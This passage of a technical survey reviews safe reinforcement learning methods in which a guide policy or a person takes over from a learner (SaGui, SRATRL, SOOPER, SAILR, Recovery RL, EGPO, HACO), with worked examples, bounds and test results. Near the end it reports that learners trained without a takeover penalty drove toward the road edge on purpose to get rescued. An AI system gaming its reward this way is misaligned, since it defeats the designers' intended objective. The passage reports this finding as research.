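Without a task reward in training, the guide could avoid every cost by standing still. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) points out that a guide that does nothing is safe in many environments but useless for training another agent. Yang and colleagues therefore reward the guide for the distance it covers at each step, with a bonus for varied actions. SAC-Lagrangian then searches for the policy with the highest combined reward and bonus within the cost limit.

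A second guide, trained for comparison on only the bonus for varied actions, was also safe but explored only a small area, probably because random movements tend to cancel out. Learners found a good policy in fewer steps when their guide had learned to explore widely.

The guide senses the hazards but not the goal. When the guide acts in the new task, the program removes the goal readings from its input.

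### When the guide stays safe

Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that is safe in its training environment is also safe in the new task if three assumptions hold:

- The robot has the same actions in both environments.
- The cost limit in the new task is at least as high as the limit in training.
- If two states look the same to the guide, every action has the same expected future cost in both, whatever policy follows.

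The third assumption is the most demanding. It would still hold if the goal moved to another corner, but not if the floor in that corner were wet and the guide had no sensor for wetness. The proof also derives the training environment from the new task by leaving out what the guide can't sense, so the physics that matters for safety is the same in both by definition.

In SaGui, the guide also has to act safely from whatever state the learner's mistake has left the robot in. Yang and colleagues argue that training "basically" ensures this, because it holds the guide's expected future cost within the limit even from states where a cost has just occurred. But the training program checks the average over many stored states, so the expected cost from some of them can exceed the limit. The learner may also leave the robot in a state the guide has rarely visited.

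The learner's unsafe step also counts towards the limit. If the limit is 5 and each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the guide may cause at most 4 more unsafe steps on average after taking over. If the guide alone uses up the whole limit, the learner's step pushes the total over it. Discounting makes the problem worse. With γ = 0.99, a guide that is unsafe on 5% of its steps has a discounted cost of about 5, but it causes 50 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode. To keep the total at 5 unsafe steps per episode, the designer would have to train the guide to a discounted limit of about 0.5.

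Zubia and colleagues, two of whom had worked on SaGui, call it a "strong assumption" that the safety dynamics stay the same. They disturb the guide's actions during its training, either with random noise or with an adversary that tries to raise the cost. A guide that stays safe under these disturbances should also cope better with a heavier robot or a more slippery floor. In their tests, some of these guides kept the whole transfer safe, while guides trained without disturbances did not. No general formula relates the noise level to the size of the change in physics, so they chose the level by experiment.

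### How long the learner gets to act

The learner's share of the steps depends on how often it makes a mistake. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the learner has the same chance of an unsafe event at each of them:

| Chance of an unsafe event per step | Learner's steps per episode | Episodes with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | practically all |
| 1% | 100 | practically all |
| 0.1% | 632 | 63% |
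| 0.01% | 952 | 10% |

In every row, the learner causes at most one unsafe event per episode. Acting alone, the learner in the first row would cause 50.

Yang and colleagues prefer this rule to a linear schedule because it gives the learner more samples of its own early in training, but that depends on the task. In the first tenth of training, the schedule gives the learner 5% of the steps, or 50 per episode. With the cost trigger, a beginner gets more than 50 steps per episode only if its chance of an unsafe event is below about 2% per step.

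Early in training, the learner's steps also all come at the start of the episode. This hardly matters in Safety Gym, where a new goal appears whenever the robot reaches the old one, so the end of an episode looks much like the beginning. But in a task with distinct stages, such as flying to a platform and then landing on it, the learner would practise the last stage only once it could get through the earlier ones without incurring a cost.

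The guide can return control to the learner before the episode ends. *Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2024) lets the learner act whenever the current cost is zero. A learner with a 1% chance of causing an unsafe event per step would then take about 990 steps per episode instead of 100, but would cause about 10 unsafe events instead of one. The 2025 version of the work keeps the guide in control after the first cost, as SaGui does.

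A designer could also choose a handover point in between. If the cost limit is 25 and the guide rarely causes a cost, handing over to the guide after the first cost event leaves most of the limit unused. Waiting for the fifth would let the same learner act for nearly 500 steps per episode.

### Tests in three rooms

Yang and colleagues tested SaGui in three Safety Gym environments, with ten runs of each experiment. The easiest, called Static, has one hazard, and neither the hazard nor the goal moves. The second has four hazards and four vases in fixed places, and only the goal moves between episodes. The hardest, called Dynamic, has eight hazards and a vase, all of which move, as does the goal. The limits were 5, 8 and 25 unsafe steps per episode.

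The guide's data alone proved insufficient in a test run only in Static. When the learner collected all the data in that room, its final policy was about as good as SaGui's, but it broke the limit early in training. The learner therefore didn't need the guide's steps to find a good policy there, and the handover rule only made training safer.

In Dynamic, the guide seems to have improved the final policy too. SaGui became safe there, but SAC-Lagrangian, the algorithm it builds on, never did when it started from scratch. The handover rule may not be the only reason, because SaGui also rewards the learner, while it is unsafe, for imitating the guide.

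The linear schedule gives a better comparison of handover rules because the rest of the method was nearly the same. It produced worse final policies, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the learner collecting too few samples of its own early in training.

They also tried training the learner in advance, with the guide's reward for movement instead of the task reward, and then letting it continue alone. This did not keep training safe, and it sometimes made the final policy worse, even though these learners had the goal sensor from the beginning. SAC-Lagrangian had particular trouble adapting because it started with estimates of the wrong reward. The exception was CPO (constrained policy optimization), an on-policy method that changes the policy in small steps to respect the limit. Its final policy in Static was much better with advance training. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy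 Learning* (2025) likewise found that CPO learned a new task in fewer steps when it started from another task's policy. Advance training can therefore save steps, but this doesn't show that it keeps the learner within the limit while it adapts.

SaGui with the cost trigger was the only method that stayed safe throughout training, apart from Expert Guided Policy Optimization, which had an expert trained on the actual task. In a 2022 workshop version, *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Simão and colleagues had made a slightly weaker claim, that the method "almost completely prevents" violations. The published curves show averages over ten runs, so individual episodes may have exceeded the limit.

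The safety record also leaves out the tests. After each round of training, the learner played 100 episodes without a guide, for a total of 5,000 episodes in Static and 15,000 in Dynamic. SaGui does not need these tests to learn, but anyone who repeats them on a real robot should count the accidents.

### A threshold for the highway

*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* adapts the cost trigger to driving in its method, SRATRL. A simulated car has to move to the rightmost lane of a busy highway and keep up a good speed. It can steer left or right, accelerate, brake or keep going unchanged. Its guide learned in a simpler highway environment and, like SaGui's guide, was rewarded for moving.

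The formula for the cost of driving close to another vehicle is:

cost = max(0, 1 − gap / (1.2 seconds × speed))

At 20 metres per second, the cost is 0 when the gap is at least 24 metres, 0.5 at 12 metres and 1 when there is no gap, so it starts to rise before a crash.

The learner starts each episode, and the guide takes over for the rest of it once the cost exceeds a threshold τ. After every 4,000 steps, the program updates the threshold:

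new τ = τ + 0.5 × (r* − r)

Here r is the recent takeover rate, the share of steps on which the guide acted, and r* is a reference rate the designer chooses. The program keeps τ between zero and a fixed maximum. If r* is 5% and the guide has recently acted on 2% of steps, τ rises by 0.015, and the learner can drive slightly closer to other cars before the guide takes over.

In medium traffic, the policies performed as follows when tested alone:

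| Policy | Reward | Cost | Episodes with a crash | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide | 30.4 | 0.25 | 1% | 18.8 |
| Untrained learner | 16.3 | 1.96 | 75% | 20.3 |
| Learner after SRATRL | 47.3 | 0.11 | 1% | 21.8 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, no guide | 43.6 | 1.69 | 8% | 20.8 |
| PPO with an adjustable penalty, no guide | 42.5 | 0.68 | 5% | 20.3 |
| Copy of the guide, trained further | 44.6 | 0.84 | 3% | 20.5 |
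| Expert Guided Policy Optimization | 44.6 | 0.60 | 3% | 20.7 |

The learner ended up with less than half the guide's cost and over 50% more reward. The copy of the guide also earned more reward than the guide, but its cost more than tripled, so a safe starting point was again not enough to keep the learner safe. The crash figures are less conclusive than the costs. With 100 test episodes per random seed, the difference between 1% and 3% is about two crashes per seed.

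The moving threshold seems to have helped. With a fixed takeover setting, the final learner's cost was 0.28, it crashed in 6% of episodes and it drove more slowly. SRATRL also pulls the learner towards the guide's actions and gives less weight to guide samples that don't suit the learner. With the fixed setting and neither of these aids, the learner crashed in 39% of test episodes, far more often than SAC-Lagrangian, which had no guide. A takeover rule can therefore make the final policy worse if the training method can't make proper use of the guide's data.

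The experiments also compared reference rates of 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 10%. All four led to a low cost by the end, and 5% gave the highest reward. That rate may not suit other tasks, because the right rate depends on how often even a good driver would incur a cost.

### Can the threshold feed on itself?

A takeover rate above the reference rate lowers the threshold, which causes more takeovers and raises the rate further. When the rate is below the reference, the threshold rises and takeovers become even less frequent. The program therefore does not hold the takeover rate at the reference. If the learner stopped improving, the threshold would usually drift to zero or to its maximum.

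It is safer for the threshold to fail by drifting to zero. The guide then takes over at the first cost of any size, as in SaGui, but the learner still starts every episode and can improve. The threshold rises again only when the guide's share falls below r*. If takeovers come at random moments, the guide acts for about half of each episode in which it takes over, so a share of 5% corresponds to a takeover in about 10% of episodes. For the threshold to rise, the learner would have to complete nine episodes out of ten without coming within 1.2 seconds of another car. If other drivers keep cutting in, even an excellent learner might not manage this, and the guide would keep taking over unnecessarily. With a reference rate of 0.1%, the learner would have to complete about 499 episodes out of 500 this way.

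The loop evidently didn't get stuck this way at the setting used for the main results. The takeover rate fell quickly early in training and stayed well below that of Expert Guided Policy Optimization.

An upward drift in the threshold is more dangerous. The cost can't exceed 1, so with a threshold of 1 the guide never takes over, and the zero takeover rate keeps the threshold high however badly the learner drives. At a threshold of 0.9 and a speed of 20 metres per second, the guide would wait until the gap was below 2.4 metres. A low takeover rate can therefore mean that the learner has become safer or that the threshold has become too lax, and the update treats both cases the same way.

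The threshold can fall much faster than it can rise, which gives some protection. With r* at 5%, it can rise by at most 0.025 per update but fall by as much as 0.475. Going from 0 to 1 takes at least 40 of the 125 updates in a training run, while going back can take three. This protection fails once takeovers have stopped altogether, so the designer should set the maximum threshold well below 1. With a maximum of 0.5, the guide would always take over when the gap is less than 0.6 seconds. It would also help to raise the threshold only when the learner's measured cost is low, instead of relying on the takeover rate.

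*ThriftyDAgger* (2021), a method for learning from a human supervisor, avoids the runaway loop. The user sets the share of steps on which the learner may ask for help, such as 5%. The program sets its risk threshold at the level that 5% of the states visited so far exceed. If every state becomes riskier, the threshold rises too, so the learner still asks for help on about 5% of steps. That protects the supervisor's time, but a learner that has become more dangerous gets no more help than before. SRATRL's update does give a more dangerous learner more help, as long as the guide still takes over sometimes.

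### What the guide's remaining steps teach

When a learner makes a mistake after 100 steps, the guide takes the other 900. The first few are probably the most useful, because they show how to recover from a situation that the learner caused. The steering demonstrations in Ross and colleagues' kart experiment lacked this kind of recovery. Once the robot is back on the guide's usual route, the remaining steps are ordinary guide samples.

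In *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) analysed whether the learner or the guide should begin a task, and which should finish it. They studied tasks such as labelling each word in a sentence, where a program makes a series of decisions and sees the loss at the end. They found that the learner should begin, because otherwise it never learns to correct its own earlier mistakes. But if an imperfect guide always finishes, the learner can settle on a policy that would be far better with a single decision changed.

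Suppose a robot can leave a room by the left or right door. The guide earns 10 after the left door and 9 after the right, where it takes a long detour. A learner could earn 20 after the right door by driving straight on. If the guide always finishes the episode, the left door looks better, and the learner never discovers that the right door can earn more. Chang and colleagues therefore let the guide finish some attempts and the learner others. With the cost trigger, the learner also finishes more episodes as it becomes safer, but the guide finishes nearly all of them early in training.

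SaGui is less exposed to this error because it estimates values one step at a time and assumes that the learner will choose the next action, rather than judging the learner's action by the total reward the guide goes on to earn. But this brings back the problem of untried actions. During training the learner never acts after an unsafe event, so nothing corrects its estimates of what its own actions would lead to there. When it later works alone, it has to keep acting after such an event. It did so successfully in Yang and colleagues' solo tests, at least in their three rooms.

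The guide's remaining steps can also be used to estimate how well the guide would do from a given state. In *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023), the learner acts up to a randomly chosen step and a guide finishes the episode. The program uses the guide's part only for this estimate, and improves the learner with data from separate episodes that the learner plays in full. *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles* (2023) warns that random handovers often happen in states where the estimate is unreliable, and makes the handover depend on how uncertain the estimate is. With a cost trigger, the handover always happens when a cost occurs, so the program collects many recordings of what happens after accidents and few of what the guide would have done just before them, which would be more useful for preventing the next one.

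### One unsafe event too late

SaGui's guide acts only after an unsafe event. This is acceptable in Safety Gym, because a robot that has entered a hazard can drive out again. But if the unsafe event is a fall that breaks the robot, the guide takes over too late to help.

Even for repeatable events, the rule can't meet a very strict limit early in training. If each unsafe event has a cost of 1, the learner's part of the average cost equals the share of episodes in which the guide takes over. With a limit of 0.05 per episode, the guide could take over in at most 5% of episodes, even if it never caused a cost itself, but a beginner would probably need the guide in nearly every episode.

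A graded cost like SRATRL's lets the guide take over earlier, but the guide must still be able to prevent a crash from the position in which it receives the car. If the car is 12 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, the guide has 1.2 seconds to avoid a collision. The guide's own crash rate of 1% comes from episodes it drove from the start, so it is weak evidence of how well the guide handles such emergencies. However, crashes stayed rare during SRATRL's training, which suggests that the guide could usually avoid them in this simulator.

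SRATRL comes with no proof that it respects a cost limit. It does have a bound on how far the reward of the learner and guide together can differ from the guide's alone:

difference ≤ √2 × (1 − ω) × R × √(−log δ) / (1 − γ)²

R is the highest reward for one step, and δ is the lowest probability that the learner gives to any action. The coefficient ω is the share of the disagreement between the two policies that falls on steps where the guide acts. With five actions, δ can be at most 0.2. For γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is then at least 17,900 × (1 − ω) × R, while the returns of any two policies can differ by at most 100R. The bound is therefore informative only if ω is above 99.4%, which means that the guide is in control almost wherever the two policies disagree, and even then it limits the difference in reward rather than harm.

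### From the simulator to the road

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the training environment was the new task's simulation with the goal removed, so the assumptions about the guide's safety were almost guaranteed to hold. On a real robot, those assumptions would be the first thing to check. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a gap between simulator and reality as inevitable, and training in many randomly varied simulations, a common remedy, as still prone to unsafe behaviour.

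SRATRL's guide came from a different environment, but that was also a simulation, in which the other cars followed standard models of driver behaviour. A further test replaced these cars with recorded traffic from US Highway 101. SRATRL's learner crashed in 9% of episodes, up from 1%, and its cost rose from 0.11 to 0.73. The copy of the guide crashed in 10% and Expert Guided Policy Optimization in 11%, so SRATRL lost most of its advantage in crashes over these two. It still crashed far less often than SAC-Lagrangian, which crashed in 39%.

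The recorded cars may make the test unfairly hard, since they follow their original paths and don't brake for the learner's car. But the learner had finished training before it encountered them, and it had no guide to take over. A designer who moves a trained learner to new traffic should therefore keep the guide ready, with the threshold set low again.

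## Falling back on the guide before harm is done

A guide that waits for an unsafe event can't prevent the first one, so the handover rule has to forecast what will happen if the learner acts. SOOPER, the method that Wendl and colleagues tried on their race car, forecasts the cost of letting the learner take one more action and then handing over to the guide. If that cost would exceed the limit, the guide takes over immediately and keeps control until the episode ends.

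### Adding up the cost in advance

At step t the learner is in state s and proposes an action a. It may go ahead only if

cost so far + γᵗ × Q(s, a) < d

The first term is the discounted cost the episode has already incurred, and d is the limit. Q(s, a) is a pessimistic forecast equal to the expected cost of taking action a and then following the guide, plus a margin for uncertainty.

The margin comes from a group of neural networks that learn to predict the next state from the same data. Their predictions usually agree in familiar situations and differ in unfamiliar ones. SOOPER adds λ times their disagreement to the cost of every step in the forecast, so a route through unfamiliar situations has a high forecast cost even if the networks predict no accident.

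Suppose the limit is 5 unsafe steps per episode and, for simplicity, there is no discounting:

| Step | Cost so far | Forecast cost | Margin | Sum | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | Learner |
| 40 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | Learner |
| 60 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4.7 | Learner |
| 61 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 | Guide, until the end |

At step 61, the learner's proposed action would take it into a narrow gap between two hazards, and the sum would exceed the limit. Handing over is safe because the check at step 60 already included the cost of doing so. If the forecast is right, the expected total is at most 4.7, although a single episode can exceed this by chance. Each check the learner passes therefore covers a handover at the next step.

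A rule that ended the learner's turn at the first cost would have done so by step 40. SOOPER lets the learner use part of the limit and reserves only what the guide is likely to need. In a later episode, the networks may predict the gap with less uncertainty, reducing the margin at step 61 to 0.4. The sum is then 4.4 and the learner is allowed to drive in, although its action and the cost so far are the same as before.

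Discounting makes the rule less strict late in an episode. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, all the steps from 500 onwards together add at most 0.66 to the sum, apart from the margin. A designer who cares about the plain count of unsafe steps should therefore check it separately, as Wendl and colleagues do in their experiments.

### Practising in a model that stops at the handover

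SOOPER also uses the networks as a simulator. After each real episode, it retrains them on all the steps so far, including the guide's. The learner then practises in simulated episodes, where it can try dangerous actions without hurting anyone.

An imagined episode ends wherever the guide would step in, and the learner receives a final reward equal to a deliberately low estimate of what the guide would earn from that point. Suppose the learner has earned 4 when it reaches the gap, and the guide would earn at least 6 more. The route through the gap is worth 10. If another route is worth 14 and never triggers the guide, the learner comes to prefer that route. It still learns to rely on the guide where it can't do better by itself.

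Without this ending, the learner would practise as though the guide would never stop it. It might value the gap at 20, drive towards it in every real episode and have the guide take over each time. Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings in two simulated tasks, balancing a pole and driving the race car. Costs stayed high, whereas with the early endings they fell and the guide stepped in less and less often. In another variant, they kept the handover rule but trained the learner with a standard constrained algorithm. It learned more slowly and ended with lower rewards.

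The learner also earns a bonus in its imagined episodes for visiting states where the networks disagree. This sends it to places where real data would reduce the margin and so let it act in more situations. A small bonus left the learner stuck in the area it already knew to be safe, and a large one made it explore more but earn less reward.

This design partly avoids the problem of learning from another policy's data. The learner practises on its own imagined actions, and the guide's real steps help make the world model behind them accurate. Chen and colleagues found that world models trained only on another policy's recordings tend to be wrong in the states the learner tries to reach. The bonus addresses this, as long as the handover rule lets the learner reach them.

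### What the guarantees assume

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within the limit in every episode. Their proof assumes that random disturbances follow a normal distribution, and that the physics, reward and cost change smoothly, at rates with known bounds. The physics must also be simple enough to learn from limited data, and the true physics must lie within the model's uncertainty range. The guide must stay within the cost limit under every version of the physics that the designer initially considers possible.

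The regret theorem says that the reward lost over N episodes is at most of the order

Γ^(7/2) × √N

where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the physics from that many episodes. Regret per episode shrinks to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N, which requires very regular physics. The theorem also needs a guide whose expected future cost is no higher than the best permitted policy's from any state, including states that only the learner would get into. The guide's actions must be partly random too, so that every action has some chance of occurring. This presumably lets the model learn a little about unusual actions even while the guide is in control.

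The experiments don't meet all of these conditions. In Safety Gym, the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard, and in the race car task it jumps at the edge of a tyre, so neither cost is smooth. The value of λ used in the proof would also be impractical. With γ = 0.99, four state variables and the remaining constants set to 1, the networks would have to be about 6,000 times more precise than the random noise to keep the margin below 5. The experiments tune λ instead. The evidence that the practical version is safe therefore comes mainly from its test results.

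### Tests in simulation and on a race car

In five simulated tasks, the guide had learned with slightly wrong physics, such as a different pole length or a car model that ignored how tyres grip the ground. SOOPER stayed within the limit in all five, and its final reward was at least as high as that of every other method that stayed within the limit. It also remained safe when random disturbances, which the guide had never experienced, changed each action by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1.

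Wendl and colleagues also trained a cautious guide solely from recorded data, using two million steps of a Safety Gym task. Starting from this guide, SOOPER kept to the limit and earned more reward than the other methods.

On the real race car, with a guide trained in a simulator, the final policy doubled the reward, and the learner stayed within the limit throughout training. The penalty for hitting a tyre rose with the car's kinetic energy, so faster crashes counted for more. In a second experiment, the guide learned from 25,000 recorded steps on the real car, about ten minutes of driving, and the learner again improved on it within the limit. Each version ran five times, so the results don't depend on one lucky run, but both come from one car on one small course.

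### Does a cautious guide hold the learner back?

Wendl and colleagues trained three guides for a crowded Safety Gym room, with different degrees of caution and different initial rewards. All three led to about the same final reward, within the limit, which suggests that caution alone does not limit what a learner can achieve.

With this handover rule, a safer guide can give the learner more freedom. If the limit is 5 and the guide is likely to incur a cost of 3 from here on, the learner can incur at most 2. If the guide's expected cost is only 1, the learner can incur up to 4. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm uses a similar effect when it looks for a safer guide before it learns the task. The learner's freedom also depends on the limit and the uncertainty.

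However, all three guides could already do the task to some extent. In a further experiment, Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal in a simpler room, which made it harder to find. They used a policy trained with the larger goal as both the guide and the learner's starting point, and SOOPER learned the new task well. When the learner started from scratch, it failed to learn the task within 200 episodes, even though the same guide was still available to keep it safe. Most of the guide's benefit therefore came from using its policy as the learner's starting point.

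In another test, the backup only braked. The learner started from the same trained policy and stayed safe, but learned more slowly than with SOOPER. The handover rule also differed, so the brake may not be the only reason. Still, the result suggests that a guide with no information about the task slows learning more than one that performs the task too carefully. Nobody has shown that a guide like Yang and colleagues', which moves about widely but has no task, would do as well under SOOPER as one that is given the goal.

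### Earlier forecasts of danger

The braking experiment used SAILR, an earlier method from *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021). SAILR deals with failures that end an episode, such as a fall. It compares the chance of failure after the learner's proposed action with the chance after the guide's action, assuming the guide is in control from then on in both cases. If the chances are 5% and 2%, the difference is 3 percentage points. The guide steps in if the difference exceeds a threshold η.

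This comparison matters when failure is likely whoever acts. If the guide would fail 95% of the time and the learner's action raises this to 96%, handing over to the guide helps very little. Under a rule based on total risk, the learner would hand over anyway and lose a chance to gather data.

Wagener and colleagues prove that the chance of failure during training exceeds the guide's by at most

(σ + η) / (1 − γ)

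where σ allows for errors in the forecast. With γ = 0.99 and a perfect forecast, a threshold of 0.001 adds at most 10 percentage points. A threshold of 0.01 makes the bound useless, because it then allows failure every time. Once training is over, the learner is almost as safe without the guide, provided it has nearly solved its training problem.

The drawback is that the learner loses reward when the guide would interrupt the best policy. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, this loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the discounted probability that the guide would interrupt that policy. If that probability is 10% and γ = 0.99, the learner may end up to 20 below the best policy, when no policy can earn more than 100. Wendl and colleagues object that nothing in SAILR ensures that this probability falls as training continues. In SOOPER, it falls as the model becomes more certain.

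SAILR also ends the learner's training episode at the handover, but with a fixed reward of −1 instead of an estimate of what the guide would earn. In tests with a simulated point robot and a running robot, it led to far fewer failures than standard constrained methods. One simple version, based only on the running robot's predicted height after the next action, had no failures during training, but its learner was consistently unsafe without the guide. Wagener and colleagues suspect that in some states this rule would have overridden every available action, so the learner could not learn to avoid intervention. Versions that used predictions several steps ahead produced learners that were safe alone.

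*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) starts without a guide and trains one. A robot is first recorded deliberately running into obstacles or knocking things over under supervision. From these recordings, one network learns to estimate the chance of an accident, and a recovery policy learns to reduce it. The recovery policy takes over whenever the learner proposes an action whose estimated chance of an accident exceeds a threshold, and the learner regains control as soon as it proposes one that doesn't.

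| Method | Forecast | When the guide steps in | Guarantee during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | Cost of the learner's action and then the guide's, with a margin | Forecast plus cost so far reaches the limit | Expected cost within the limit in every episode |
| SAILR | Chance of failure after the learner's action, minus that after the guide's | Difference exceeds η | Chance of failure close to the guide's |
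| Recovery RL | Chance of failure if learner and guide go on sharing control | Chance exceeds a threshold | None |

In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per accident as the next best method. On a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles, the ratio was about three times as high, though each method was run only three times. The recordings of accidents were essential, though in one task 1,000 recorded steps were enough.

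In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when an accident happened. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, since the same warning could summon a human supervisor. But it also means that the forecast often detected the danger and the recovery policy was too weak or took over too late. SOOPER's forecast is better suited to this problem because it estimates the harm the guide itself would incur after the learner's next action.

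### Exploring according to the remaining budget

Some learners become more cautious as less of their cost limit remains. An in-context learner is a network that adapts to a new task by reading a record of its earlier steps, without changing its weights. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025) gave such a learner its cost limit as an input. It acted more boldly when the limit was higher.

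Its caution depended entirely on what it had learned in earlier training. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) added an explicit check. Several networks forecast the cost of each possible action and what follows it, and the method compares the highest forecast with the remaining budget. If that forecast exceeds the budget by 2, the method multiplies the action's probability by e⁻², or about 0.14, then rescales all the probabilities. No guide takes over, and a risky action remains possible. After a few episodes, the method earned more reward in four of five tests and had the same or lower cost in all five. In the fifth test, both cost and reward were lower, so the check was probably too strict.

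In Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, the learner copies recordings of a guide that searches according to its budget. In one task, the guide looks for a hidden goal on a grid with 50 hidden obstacles. In each cell, it tries a new move with probability

0.1 + 0.9 × remaining budget / largest budget

and otherwise waits, though never more than twice in a row. With the full budget of 15 it always tries something new, and with 3 left it does so 28% of the time. It never repeats a move that incurred a cost. Once it has found the goal, it stops searching and takes the shortest path that it knows to be free of cost.

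The recordings have to include small budgets as well as large ones. If every recorded episode starts with the largest budget, the learner rarely sees how to behave when little is left. On the grid, recordings with varied budgets reduced the share of episodes that went over budget by 8.5 percentage points. Results elsewhere were less clear, because the basic learner's reward rose in all five tasks but its cost also rose in three of them.

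Another method, A-Lag, makes the learner more cautious after an episode that went over budget and less cautious after one that stayed under. Its average cost was lower than the basic learner's in all five tasks, and its final reward was lower in four. But A-Lag forecasts only the cost of the next step and can't guarantee staying within budget. In a task with a simulated four-legged robot, it went over budget in 18% of episodes, against 36% for the basic learner, but its overruns were twice as large, so the average excess was the same. Kwon and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both how often a learner exceeds its budget and by how much. At these rates, adjusting caution to the budget can supplement a handover rule but can't replace one.

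### When the forecast is wrong

All of these rules depend on the forecast, so an overconfident model makes the learner hand over to the guide too late. In the worked episode, suppose the networks agree about the gap and give it a margin of 0.4, but all are wrong and the true expected cost is 4 instead of 2. The check gives 4.4, the learner drives in, and the episode costs 6 on average. Networks trained on the same data can easily make the same mistake, especially in places where that data contains no accidents.

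Small errors can also add up. In Kwon and colleagues' analysis of their budget check, the safety margin at the next step is at least the current margin minus the forecast errors. If those errors total 0.02 per step, a margin of 2 could disappear within 100 steps, even though each check looked sound.

If the model is underconfident, the learner collects few or no samples of its own. With a margin of 4 and a forecast cost of 1, the sum in the example reaches the limit of 5 at the first step, so the guide acts for the whole episode. The guide's data makes the model more certain along the guide's route but hardly anywhere else. The margin for the gap therefore stays large, so the guide may take over again in the next episode, and SOOPER's exploration bonus can't help if the learner never gets control.

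An overconfident model tends to correct itself because the learner runs into the costs that the forecast missed, but this happens only after harm is done. An underconfident model produces a perfect safety record, so the only signs of the error are slow learning and frequent handovers. When Wendl and colleagues increased λ in the pole-balancing task, the learner respected the limit more consistently and lost only a little reward. This result favours starting with too much pessimism, at least where a guide already performs the task reasonably well.

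The designer can also use SOOPER's handovers to test the forecast. Since the guide stays in control until the end of the episode, the designer can compare its actual cost with the cost that the model predicted at the handover. If the actual cost is higher on average, λ is too small. If it is far lower, the designer can reduce λ and let the learner act for longer. But these comparisons cover only the states in which the guide took over, so the designer can't use them to find dangers that the model did not predict at all.

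## When an expert decides to take over

An expert who watches the learner may notice dangers that no cost model predicts. A driving instructor, for example, takes the wheel when a situation looks dangerous, without calculating the expected number of collisions. Several methods, most of them tested in driving simulators, let a trained policy or a person take over from the learner in a similar way. Their main difficulty is that a learner that drives differently from the expert may be about to crash, or may have found a better way to drive.

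### Taking over when an action looks wrong

*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives control to an expert policy whenever the learner proposes an action that the expert would be unlikely to take. Suppose the car is approaching a traffic cone, and the expert would brake with probability 0.7, steer left with probability 0.28 and accelerate with probability 0.02. With a threshold of η = 0.05, the learner may brake or steer left, but if it tries to accelerate, the expert acts instead.

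An expert that rarely does anything unsafe can't often take a dangerous action, so the actions it takes fairly often should be safe for the learner too. If the expert's chance of an unsafe action is at most ε at every step, the expected discounted number of unsafe steps during training is at most

ε/(1 − γ) × (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ))

where K is the size of the largest region of actions that the rule allows in any state. For the expert driving alone, the limit would be ε/(1 − γ). With η = 0.05, the bound is at least 21 times as high as that, so the case for the method's safety rests on its experiments.

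In those experiments, the learner drove a simulated car through traffic and obstacles in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates new road layouts. It trained for about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving, with almost no collisions. Driving alone on new roads, it then reached its destination in 85% of episodes and averaged 0.56 collisions per episode. The expert reached its destination in 86% of episodes and averaged 1.26 collisions. SAC-Lagrangian, which had no expert, succeeded in 65% of episodes and averaged 2.21 collisions. When a hand-written rule triggered takeovers based on the distance to other vehicles and the road's edge, the learner's success rate fell to 57%. Raising η above 0.05 also made the learner worse, because it had less freedom to explore.

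### Credit for being rescued

Takeovers can teach the learner to drive badly so that the expert takes over. Suppose the learner steers towards the edge of the road, and the expert takes over and drives to the destination. The episode earns a high reward, so the estimated value of steering towards the edge rises. SAILR prevents this by ending the learner's training episode at the takeover. Peng and colleagues' Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO) instead limits the number of takeover steps per episode and adjusts a penalty until the learner stays within the limit. When Peng and colleagues removed the penalty, the learner drove straight for the edge of the road and never reached its destination when tested without the expert.

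In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) replaced the expert policy with a person. Their method, HACO, uses no reward or cost signal. Whenever the person takes over, training raises the estimated value of the person's action and lowers that of the action it replaced. Bootstrapping then carries these values back to earlier steps. Without a takeover penalty, this learner also drove toward the edge of the road and had a success rate of zero.

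With a person, the size of the penalty needs more care, because people react late. The learner may drift towards a cone and already be steering away from it when the person grabs the wheel. A fixed penalty would then punish the correct action. In the test with a fixed penalty, the learner ended up staying at its starting point. HACO therefore applies a penalty only at the first step of a takeover, and makes it

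1 − cosine of the angle between the learner's action and the person's

Each action is a vector with steering and acceleration as its coordinates. The penalty is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

### Fifty minutes of supervision

HACO trained for 30,000 steps, which took about 50 minutes. The person drove for 8,316 of them, or 28%. When the learner was tested alone on new roads, it succeeded in 83% of episodes, compared with 98% for the person. SAC, a standard algorithm, reached 82% when it was penalized for collisions, but it needed a million steps.

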